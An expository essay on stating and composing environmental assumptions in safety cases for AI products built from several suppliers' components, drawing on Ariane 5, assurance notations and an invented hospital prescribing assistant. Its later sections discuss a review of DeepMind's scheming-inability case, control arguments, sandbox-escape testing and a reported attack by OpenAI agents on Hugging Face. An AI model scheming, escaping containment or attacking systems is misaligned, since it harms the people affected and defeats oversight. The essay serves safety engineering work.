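# Stating and composing environmental assumptions in safety cases for AI systems built from several models and tools

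## Safety cases, components and the conditions they depend on

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The builders of nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to license a plant. Someone other than the author reviews the case, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which engineers came to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. The paper proposes the same method for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It also reports the criticism that a safety case can give false comfort because a good one is hard to write and review, and it acknowledges that there is little empirical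 evidence on how well the method works.

Many AI products combine several models and tools, often from different suppliers. Each supplier tested its part under particular conditions, including the behaviour of the other parts. Anyone arguing that the whole product is safe therefore has to know what each part depends on and whether the rest of the product provides it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

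A claim is a statement that its author holds to be true, such as "the system can tolerate the failure of any single component". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets the rules for a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, defines an argument as a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim. The claims at the bottom of the diagram rest on evidence, such as test results, reviews, or a fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that could lead to a given harm. The working group cautions that drawing an argument shows what its author asserts but does not make those assertions true.

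A safety case holds only under certain conditions. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a hypothetical AI model whose developer claims it has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The developer supports this claim by testing the model's capabilities. Because users keep finding better ways to prompt models and build software around them, the case includes one margin for a year of such improvements and another for further training. Once the improvements have used up those margins, the developer must prepare a new case, even if the original tests have not changed.

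### The environment depends on where one draws the line

A component is a separately built or supplied part of a system, such as a model, a filter, a tool or the platform they run on. Its environment is everything outside it that affects it, including the system's other components.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an autopilot, whose environment includes the airframe, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail, and the people and other systems it interacts with. A sensor maker would instead treat the sensor as the system and the autopilot as part of its environment. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues) allows both views because it defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, whether hardware, software or humans.

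The environment of a language model in a product includes the filter in front of it, the tools it calls and the users who write to it. For the filter, the model is part of the environment. If the system is defined as the whole product, it contains both the model and the filter, but the users are still part of its environment. A statement like "the filter removes malicious instructions" can therefore be a claim that one supplier has to prove and a condition that another supplier assumes.

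Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment, because that is where the possible harms could occur. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. General-purpose AI models fit badly into this scheme because their developers make them as components for many applications and typically do not know where a given copy will run or what will surround it. On Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the application developer has to describe the environment and analyse the hazards, which leaves open what the model's developer could usefully promise in advance.

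### Assumptions, requirements and context

An environmental assumption is a statement about a component's environment that must be true for the claims about the component to hold. A guarantee is what the component is claimed to do when its assumptions hold. A contract pairs a component's assumptions with its guarantees.

Suppose a company has tested a translation model only on texts of up to 2,000 words. Its contract might guarantee that the model will not leave out any sentence of the original, on the assumption that no text reaching the model exceeds 2,000 words. The contract does not cover a text of 5,000 words, so the company has not broken it even if the model translates that text badly.

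A requirement is a statement that somebody has to make true. For example, the buyer of the translation model might add a splitter, a small program that cuts long documents into pieces, and require that no piece exceed 2,000 words. This requirement is worded almost the same as the model's assumption, but the splitter's programmer is responsible for meeting it and may fail. To discharge an assumption is to show that it holds, using another component's guarantee or evidence about the outside world. If the programmer can show that the splitter meets its requirement, the splitter's guarantee discharges the model's assumption.

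Software engineers have long confused statements about how the world is with statements about how it should be. The University of Washington course page *Optative vs. indicative moods* gives an example from the computer scientist Michael Jackson, the statement that everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes. If this is a fact about the world, the designer can ignore bare feet, but if it is a wish, someone has to stand at the bottom and turn barefoot people away. A designer who hasn't decided which reading applies can't answer the page's question about what happens when someone without shoes gets on.

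Context, the third element, defines the terms used in a claim. For example, it establishes whether "2,000 words" counts numerals and hyphenated compounds. Two suppliers who count differently can each meet their contracts while the combination fails. The boundary between context and assumptions is less clear in practice, because the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also lets authors use context to narrow a claim, as in "for news articles". This protects the author but leaves the buyer to ensure that the inputs are all news articles, so such a restriction is better treated as an assumption.

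The working group's notation defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard, the company behind the assurance-case software ASCE, explains that an assumption has no support in this argument and may mark a matter that another party addresses. Component suppliers normally have to rely on such assumptions. The supplier of the translation model, for example, cannot prove anything about the length of its customers' documents, but it can tell them that the length matters.

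### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES set up an inquiry board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the figures to the main computer.

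The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit's measuring platform before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, this feature let controllers restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, as they did once in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The project kept it for commonality. Lions wrote that this was presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

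The alignment routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The conversion raised an error and the standby unit shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data that the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees and broke up.

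The reused software therefore depended on an environmental assumption that horizontal bias would stay within the range of a 16-bit integer for as long as the alignment routine ran. On Ariane 4 it did, by a wide margin. The engineers' analysis had found seven variables whose conversion might fail in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because the project wanted to keep the processor's load under 80 per cent. The three seemed safe, either because they were physically limited or because the margin was large, and partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision. But Lions found no reference to the justification directly in the source code, and the volume of project documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The board also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected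 variables, and it seems that nobody had worked out why the assumption held on Ariane 4.

The supplier could have tested the inertial unit by feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault, but the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so the supplier had no instruction to test against it. The company in charge of the whole launcher could also have found the fault in its simulation facility, which ran complete flights with much of the real equipment in place. The original plan included the inertial units, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified on their own. Lions accepted that the technical arguments for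 this were valid, but still saw a definite risk in assuming that a critical unit's own qualification, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for a different rocket.

The unit had meanwhile met its specification, which required the processor to stop whenever the software detected an exception. A tester who checked the unit against that specification would have passed it. The rule makes sense for random hardware faults, since a healthy spare takes over, but it does not help when both units run the same software and undergo the same motion. The board attributed the loss to errors in both the specification and the design.

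Software engineers soon disagreed about the remedy. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the reuse of a module without a precise specification. They wanted the limit written into the code as a precondition, a condition that any caller must satisfy, and thought that reviewers would then probably have caught the mismatch. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, answered that the precondition they printed would have missed the error, because it applied to a number that was already an integer, whereas the failure occurred in the conversion to one. That mistake is easy to correct, but his other objection is more serious. The supplier did not have the flight profile, and the fault arose from the unit's operation inside a larger system for which another company was responsible. A reviewer with a correctly written limit would have had nothing to compare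 it with. Ladkin (1998), who examined both papers, thought Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken and Garlington's criticism broadly correct, but for his own reasons reached a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's.

Nuseibeh (1997) argues in *Ariane 5* that the decision to leave the variable unprotected was correct when the engineers made it but became wrong when the requirements changed, and that the project failed by not revisiting it. This explanation fits the facts at least as well as the complaint about missing specifications, but "correct" is too strong because, as far as the board could find, nobody had tested the decision against a trajectory.

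Garlington's objection shows why writing down a limit is not enough. Either the supplier had to tell the people who knew the trajectory about the limit, or they had to tell the supplier about the trajectory. The agencies' remedy, set out in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), includes communication in both directions. Equipment makers are to report upwards how their units behave, in normal operation and in failure, and system engineers are to pass down how they will use each unit in flight. Lions likewise recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about values supplied by other equipment, and check each one against the declared restrictions on that equipment's use.

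### A prescribing assistant and three tasks

Knowledge is split in much the same way in products built around a language model. An invented example is a hospital prescribing assistant. A doctor types a question about a patient's medicine, and a document retriever finds relevant passages in the hospital's guidelines and the patient's record. An input filter screens text on its way to the language model for instructions that would divert the model from its task. The language model then drafts a recommendation. If this needs a dose, the model calls a dose calculator, an ordinary program that computes it from figures such as the patient's weight. The doctor reads the recommendation and decides what to prescribe. All the components run on a software platform, which carries messages between them and keeps the logs. The components come from different suppliers. The hospital's own software team combined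 them, so it is the integrator, the party responsible for the whole system's safety case.

The hospital's team has not seen inside most of these components, which come from suppliers who have never seen the hospital. Before the team can argue that the assistant is safe, it needs each supplier's assumptions recorded where an outsider can find them and in words that an outsider can test. It must then compose the assumptions by comparing each one with the guarantees of the other components and the evidence about the hospital. Any that no component discharges are remaining assumptions, which the safety case for the whole assistant must state and support. The team must also check the assumptions for conflicts before the assistant goes into use, and check afterwards that they still hold. A supplier may replace a model, or a ward may begin to treat a different kind of patient, so a condition that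 held on the day of approval can later fail even if every component still meets its contract.

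## How an environmental assumption is written down

Ariane 5's outside reviewers missed the crucial assumption among the project's documents. A record that could have helped them needs seven fields: the condition, the component and version that rely on it, the claim that fails without it, the party who must make it true, the evidence that it is true, how someone would notice a breach, and a date or event that triggers a review.

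### The seven fields

The condition should be a full sentence that makes only one claim, because a sentence that makes two can be half true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks for this form in its notation. It also lists words, including "normal", "appropriate" and "timely", that mean almost nothing until the author defines them in verifiable terms. For example, an author could replace "Horizontal bias stays in its normal range" with the verifiable condition "Horizontal bias does not exceed 32,767 while the alignment routine runs".

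The record names a version because suppliers change their products. SCSC warns that test results from one version of a program may not support a claim about the next, and a new version can also add or remove assumptions.

Naming the claim that fails if an assumption is false tells the reader how serious the failure would be, but it is easy to name the wrong claim. If the Ariane record had mentioned only the alignment result, the failure would have looked harmless, but the claim at risk was that the unit would supply any flight data at all.

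The party that writes down a condition often depends on another party to make it true. The supplier of the inertial unit could not control the trajectory, so its record of the condition would have had to name the people who chose the trajectory.

Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, written for analysts, warns that assumptions are of little use without evidence. Goal Structuring Notation lets a supplier leave an assumption unsupported, but the integrator can collect evidence the supplier lacks. Even an empty evidence field is useful, since on Ariane it would have shown that the trajectory check was missing.

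Detecting a breach of an environmental assumption sometimes requires an indirect measurement. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car approved only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car has a rain sensor for its automatic wipers, which switch to rapid wiping at an intensity below the approved limit. Its designers can therefore use rapid wiping as the signal that the car is about to leave its approved conditions, and any error makes the warning early rather than late.

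Safety engineers can model the review field on the existing hazard log, the running list of a project's known dangers. In *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the UK Ministry of Defence tells projects to review the log at regular intervals and keep it for the whole life of the system. Staff close entries that no longer matter but do not delete them. A register of assumptions needs reviews triggered by events as well as dates, because a new launcher or a new ward can invalidate an entry the day after its annual review.

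### Facts about the environment and demands on the system

The condition field is for facts about the environment, but it is easy to put a wish or a design decision there instead. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers of critical systems keep these apart. For an autopilot, the engineers first describe the environment and then write system requirements, which state the effects the autopilot should have on it, such as holding the aeroplane's altitude within a given range. In hazard analysis, they examine the environment and the requirements together for circumstances that could cause harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They then write safety specifications, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail, for example by requiring that no single fault cause a catastrophe. They design the autopilot's inner workings later.

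The invented prescribing assistant shows why the order matters. "Some of the hospital's patients are under 18" describes the environment. "The assistant recommends a dose of the medicine that the doctor names" is a system requirement. Together, they reveal the hazard that a child may receive an adult's dose. The hospital's team could respond with a safety specification that the assistant gives no dose if the record shows a patient under 18 or lacks a date of birth. If the team instead writes "all patients are adults" in its register, it turns the hazard into an assumption, and somebody has to keep the assistant off the children's wards for that assumption to hold.

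Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They say investigators have always traced the failure to the check that those requirements cover the hazards, and sometimes further back, to the description of the environment. Their main example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. This record comes from an industry that understands its code. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers lack such knowledge of systems built by machine learning, so an AI product could fail to meet its safety requirements, or those requirements could fail to cover the hazards.

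### Assumption, context and justification in Goal Structuring Notation

In Goal Structuring Notation, an author draws an assumption as an oval attached to a claim or to a strategy, which explains how lower claims support a higher one. In SCSC's example, the strategy is to argue that the developers have eliminated every hazard, on the assumption that they have identified all the credible hazards.

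An assumption applies to everything below it in the diagram, where the author does not repeat it. This saves work for a single author, but readers can miss assumptions when several suppliers contribute. If a hospital writes "all text is in English" beside its top claim, the condition covers every supplier's argument underneath, but a supplier who reads only its own part of the diagram will not see it. If a filter's supplier writes the same words near the bottom, someone reading the top claim may never learn that the claim depends on this condition.

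A justification gives a reason for a claim or method, such as that an industry standard permits it, and applies only to the element it is attached to. Authors sometimes use context for statements that matter more to the argument than a definition does. SCSC gives the example of a claimed failure rate with a context box reading "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause disables several parts in the same way. The context box makes this statement look like background, but if the statement is false, the failure rate could be badly wrong. SCSC would make it an assumption.

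SCSC's *GSN and SACM* explains how to convert a diagram into the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common data format for such arguments. Assumptions become claims labelled "assumed" and justifications become claims labelled "axiomatic". This keeps the two distinct, so a program can list all the assumptions in a large case. Each oval still contains only an identifier and a sentence, so the owner, evidence and review date need a separate register, which the identifier can link to.

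### Assumptions in a Security Target

The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 for evaluating and certifying the security of IT products, have stricter rules for assumptions. The developer writes a Security Target, which states the threats to the product and its assumptions, objectives and requirements. The assumptions may concern the premises, the staff, connections to other equipment or parts of the product outside the evaluation. One of the standard's examples is that users will not write down their passwords.

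Evaluators treat these assumptions as true and do not test them. The developer therefore may not assume anything about how the evaluated product behaves, because that behavior would then be exempt from evaluation. Evaluators can still object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product.

Each assumption also needs at least one objective for the environment, and the developer has to explain why achieving the objectives would make the assumption true. The Common Criteria's examples include the assumption that users will have sufficient training and the objective that the operational environment shall ensure they receive "appropriate training" before they start. This solves the escalator problem on paper, because the document states both the fact and the demand that somebody bring it about. But an operational environment cannot train anyone, so the buyer has to work out which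 department will do it and how much training is "appropriate", a word on SCSC's list.

A more serious weakness concerns third-party components. If the evidence needed to evaluate such a component is unavailable, the Common Criteria place it in the environment and require an objective that it works as intended. A hospital could treat a supplier's closed language model this way. The paperwork would be complete, but the entry would state none of the conditions that matter, since nobody can check whether a model works as intended without a statement of what the supplier intended. A separate evaluation may cover the component, and the standard has composition rules for combining the results.

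### Operational design domains and York's guidance

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed a system or component. The self-driving vehicle industry has standard headings for writing one. In 2020, the British standards body BSI published *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, known as PAS 1883, which influenced the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI has withdrawn the 2020 text, and its *PAS 1883:2025* is a guide to applying ISO 34503. A reader who finds "PAS 1883" in a safety case therefore has to check the year.

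ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft that preceded the international standard, divides conditions into scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (such as other road users). These headings work as a checklist. An author who has written nothing under "connectivity" can see the gap, which would be easy to miss in a safety argument without such headings. The draft also calls for objective boundaries, so that a tester can tell whether a given situation is inside the domain.

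ISO's draft separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the vehicle will run, and from the current operational domain, the conditions it is in now. For the hospital's filter, the ODD is English text, the target domain is whatever the hospital's records contain, and the current domain is the letter it is screening. Developers can take the condition for the register from the ODD, get the evidence by comparing the ODD with the target domain, and detect a breach by checking the current domain. The draft does not cover how to monitor the conditions, so developers have to work out that last check themselves.

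Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, extend the approach from cars to other autonomous systems. Version 1.1 of their guidance, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, so the advice on operating context is largely unchanged since 2022. In the first stage, the developer defines what the system does on its own. Their office delivery robot carries packages but relies on a person to load them safely, which is an environmental assumption. The developer then models the operating domain, describes scenarios within it, and validates both. The developer must then argue that the model includes everything that affects safety and describes each element in enough detail.

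How much detail an assumption needs depends on the system. In Hawkins and colleagues' examples, "doors" is too coarse for the office robot because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door. "People" is likewise too coarse for a shuttle bus among pedestrians, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

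The York guidance provides more of the seven fields than the other methods. Its validation reports contain evidence, and a later stage deals with recognising that the system has left its domain. However, it covers the autonomous system as a whole and leaves the requirements of individual components to other guidance.

### Why a component's domain differs from the system's

A hospital could write an operational design domain (ODD) for its assistant under headings such as wards, staff and medicines. These would not help the supplier of an input filter, and neither would the junctions and road surfaces listed in a vehicle's ODD. The filter receives text, so its ODD covers languages, file formats, lengths and sources. It does the same job in a heart clinic as in a bank, and may fail on a letter in Polish in either place.

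Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) found a similar split in descriptions of bad weather. An ODD can describe rain by its drop size and intensity, or by how far people can see through it. The physical description relates more directly to the effect on sensors, while visibility is easier to understand and more likely to appear in forecasts and past records. The Catapult concluded that an ODD may need both, because nobody can reliably infer one from the other. Similarly, nobody can deduce from "adult wards" that the records are in English, so the integrator has to check a sample of the records.

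For every situation inside the system's ODD, the inputs that reach each component must fall inside that component's ODD. This is harder to ensure when a component's ODD has gaps. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for detecting tumours in medical images whose training data supports its use only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A hospital that lists "adults" as its domain includes 50-year-old patients, whom the tool does not support. It could send their images to a radiologist instead, or ask the supplier for more data.

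It could also shrink the system's ODD until every component's assumptions hold. That makes the safety claim easier to prove but the product less useful. SCSC tells reviewers to watch for this, and gives the example of an argument that a system is safe on Tuesdays.

### The prescribing assistant's register

The invented register below starts from the suppliers' wording. The hospital's team keeps two suppliers' assumptions about patients separate, even though they may look like duplicates, because it may replace one component and not the other. The hidden instructions mentioned in the register are the kind that the input filter screens for.

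| Entry | Component and version | Assumption | Guarantee that fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Input filter 2.3 | All text reaching the model passes through the filter. | No text reaching the model contains hidden instructions. |
| F2 | Input filter 2.3 | The text is in English. | Same as F1 |
| R1 | Document retriever 1.8 | The index contains approved documents. | Every guideline passage that the retriever returns is an exact copy from an approved document. |
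| M1 | Language model, March 2026 release | The text contains no hidden instructions. | The draft recommendation agrees with the passages supplied. |
| M2 | Language model, March 2026 release | The patient is an adult. | Same as M1 |
| C1 | Dose calculator 4.0 | The patient is an adult. | The dose is correct for the patient's figures. |
| C2 | Dose calculator 4.0 | The weight is in kilograms. | Same as C1 |
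| P1 | Software platform 6.1 | The administrators are trustworthy. | Every message arrives unaltered by its set route, and the log records it. |

The remaining fields are the hospital's to fill in. No supplier could have done so.

| Entry | Who must make it true | Evidence so far | Sign of a breach | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Hospital's software team | Routing settings; a test message sent by each route | Text in the model's log without the filter's stamp | The team adds a tool or a source of text |
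| F2 | Medical records office | None | A language detector reports another language | A new clinic sends records, or after a year |
| R1 | Medicines committee | The committee's list | A document in the index but not on the list | The index changes |
| M1 | Filter's supplier | The supplier's test report | A draft that departs from the doctor's question | Either supplier issues a new version |
| M2, C1 | Ward managers | List of wards with access | A date of birth that makes the patient under 18 | Another ward gets access |
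| C2 | Nobody yet | None | A large jump from the patient's last recorded weight | The hospital changes its scales or record software |
| P1 | Head of hospital IT | Staff checks; list of administrator accounts | A change to the settings that no one requested | An administrator joins or leaves |

Filling in the second table reveals problems that the first does not show. The calculator gets the patient's weight from the language model, whose guarantee does not mention units, so entry C2 has no owner. A check for impossible weights would miss some unit errors, because a 70-kilogram patient weighs about 154 pounds, and 154 is also a plausible weight in kilograms. The team therefore compares each weight with the last one on record, but this does not work on a patient's first visit.

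The sign of breach in entry P1 is weaker than it seems. The administrators control the platform that keeps the log, so a dishonest administrator might remove the evidence. The team would need a copy of the log that the administrators cannot change.

Entry R1 is too vague to test. It does not specify who approves a document or whether a guideline remains approved after somebody edits it. "The index" is also unclear, because the retriever searches patients' records as well as guidelines. Those records contain letters from outside the hospital, none of which the medicines committee has approved.

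The team rewrites the entry as "Every guideline file in the index has the same checksum as a file on the medicines committee's current approved list." A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and with a suitable method any edit will almost certainly change it. A program can compare the index with the list every night, and anyone who runs it on the same files will get the same answer.

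The new sentence covers less than the old one appeared to. It omits the patients' records, so the team must ask the retriever's supplier what it assumes about them and record the answer in a separate entry. A checksum also cannot show that the committee approved the right guideline. The team closes the old R1 but keeps it in the register, where readers of an earlier version of the safety case can find what that version relied on.

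## What developers disclose about the environment their components need

In the invented hospital example, each supplier provided a sentence or two about what its component relied on. The safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is one way to judge how much real developers disclose, because a team of outside reviewers has since examined it claim by claim.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

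DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It claimed that to do such harm, a model would need both stealth matching that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly its knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It supported this claim with published research and its own analysis of threats. DeepMind then claimed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities because it had done poorly on test tasks designed to stand in for real scheming.

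*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the six, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby. It aims for a case with no remaining credible doubts that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic, drew its own model of the system, worked out routes to harm and wrote counter-arguments.

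The reviewers saw none of DeepMind's internal engineering documents, so whatever they report as missing may be missing only from the published paper. Their contact with DeepMind was also limited. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The closest precedent they know of is the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but they mention their limited contact with the developer as a difference from that work.

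They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their complaints, such as the lack of numerical risk targets, are too harsh if the case was meant as research. Their complaints about the environment are valid either way, because nobody can reuse an argument without knowing which system it concerns.

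The reviewers also found the case's main claim clear and its tests thoughtful, and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They considered the case more open about its structure and some of its weak points than most public justifications for deploying such models. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and did not single out DeepMind.

### The system around the model

DeepMind's main claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y", but the reviewers could not confidently determine what X or Y referred to. X might be the language model alone, or it might also include long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). Y was "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, with its about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind had not stated which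 teams would use the model or for what.

Barrett and colleagues drew a model of a realistic internal deployment to show why this matters, even though a defender of the case could argue that a language model unable to scheme is unable to scheme anywhere. Their model has eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts and stores memory, the gateway to tools, and the safety monitors. DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven, the language model.

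The other ten components can supply what the language model lacks. A model that shows little awareness of its situation in a short test may learn a great deal from its prompts, retrieved documents and memory of earlier sessions. The scaffolding can also chain together file reads and configuration changes that each look harmless, so the model needs less stealth of its own. The reviewers inferred this from the architecture and did not demonstrate it on Gemini. Still, their conclusions imply an environmental assumption that belongs in a register, namely that no other component gives the model the awareness or concealment it lacked in the tests.

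DeepMind also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Knight Capital's loss fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update exceeded it, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Neither company's staff needed stealth, because they had access to a channel through which one bad change could spread widely. Whether Gemini has such access depends on what "internal deployment" covers.

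The case also had an unclear expiry date. DeepMind extended it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, without tying that limit to anything measurable. The case relies on the model lacking planning and situational awareness, but the reviewers point out that these abilities make a model more useful, so the developer is working to add them. They want developers to name the events that would invalidate a case, such as a model update or a wider deployment.

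Their other recommendations would give an integrator much of what it needs. Developers should identify the exact version under review and state who will have access, which tasks and how much autonomy they permit, which tools and networks the system can reach, and how isolated they assume it is from other systems. If some of this information has to stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists and show it to trusted reviewers.

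### A place for assumptions since 2024

DeepMind could have found a place for these details in a framework published the year before. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Define the whole deployment, which they call the macrosystem, and the setting in which it will operate. The macrosystem includes people and ordinary software. For GPT-4, it would take in OpenAI's millions of running copies and the contractors who review flagged outputs.
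2. List the unacceptable outcomes, for example that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the server.
3. Justify the assumptions about the deployment setting, for example that the weights are secure from human thieves, or that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as an agent together with a classifier that monitors its output.
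5. Show that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Show the same for subsystems acting on one another.

The third step is stricter than Goal Structuring Notation, which lets an author leave an assumption unsupported. It is also hard to carry out, because a developer can write good terms of service and cut off customers who break them, but claiming that every customer will obey means predicting the behavior of people the developer doesn't know.

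The order of the steps suits a company that deploys its own models, which settles its assumptions about the outside world first and examines how its subsystems affect one another last. An integrator works in the opposite direction, from finished components to the whole system. Buhl and colleagues don't cover integrators, because their definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on frontier models.

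Clymer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of argument that need very different amounts of information about the environment. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server, while in a control argument the developer claims only that it could not do so given the restrictions around it. A supplier with a sound inability argument could sell its model with almost no conditions, at least regarding catastrophes, but one with a control argument has to tell the buyer exactly which restrictions to reproduce. DeepMind called its case an inability argument but relied on human oversight, and its reviewers noted the confusion. A buyer who trusted the label could leave out the oversight the argument depends on.

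Later templates put the conditions into the claim itself. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built reusable templates from a review of 112 studies. They want safety case authors to write conditional claims, which state the context, the limits of the author's control, and the author's assumptions about the system's capabilities. They give two reasons that apply directly to products with several suppliers. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts, the documents it retrieves and its tools, so nobody can assess its safety apart from them. Many products also run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice.

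The second reason matters for the hospital's register because two of its entries name the language model's March 2026 release. If the supplier puts a new model behind the same product name, those entries will describe a model the hospital no longer runs, and no one could tell from the register. The hospital needs the supplier either to guarantee that the old release will stay available or to promise notice before any change.

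Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI safety cases have a deeper fault than unstated conditions. In their view, writers on frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because the developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. In safety engineering, the older field the three come from, a safety case follows a product from early development until its withdrawal and rests on a systematic search for hazards. Aircraft makers, they note, justify calling an aeroplane safe by pointing to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, rather than to the lack of crashes in tests.

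This criticism also applies to what a supplier can tell its customers. A supplier that only tests the finished product can report the test conditions but may not know why the product worked under them. The Ariane project was in that position with horizontal bias. A supplier that has recorded its decisions can say, for example, that its filter needs English text because it trained the filter only on English. The hospital then knows that letters in Polish are a real danger, not just an untested case.

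Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals to divide the argument into separate cases for stages of a model's life, such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. They do accept that a safety case can contain analyses of individual components. In their example, the main claim is that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a given operational context, with the context left blank for the author to fill in. They suggest "part of a critical transport infrastructure" or public access through an API, a channel through which other programs can use the model. The blank is useful because these two contexts would call for very different evidence, but an entry of a few words would leave an integrator with many of the questions that DeepMind's reviewers asked about "internal deployment".

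### What OpenAI states about its own premises

OpenAI has set out how to make a safety case for training a new model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the operating conditions for three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work, and in external deployment, other people and organisations can use them. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

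The most definite condition applies to research, where OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it rebuilt its systems to cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet. OpenAI explains that preventing harm during training depends heavily on containment, because it cannot yet count on a model's good behaviour. To gather evidence that the containment holds, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents from which they should be isolated. This comes close to a complete record of an assumption, because the condition is a single testable statement and a breach can be observed.

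The definition of internal deployment is looser, since "practical work" could cover almost any task or tool. The difference between a test and practical work matters even inside one company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

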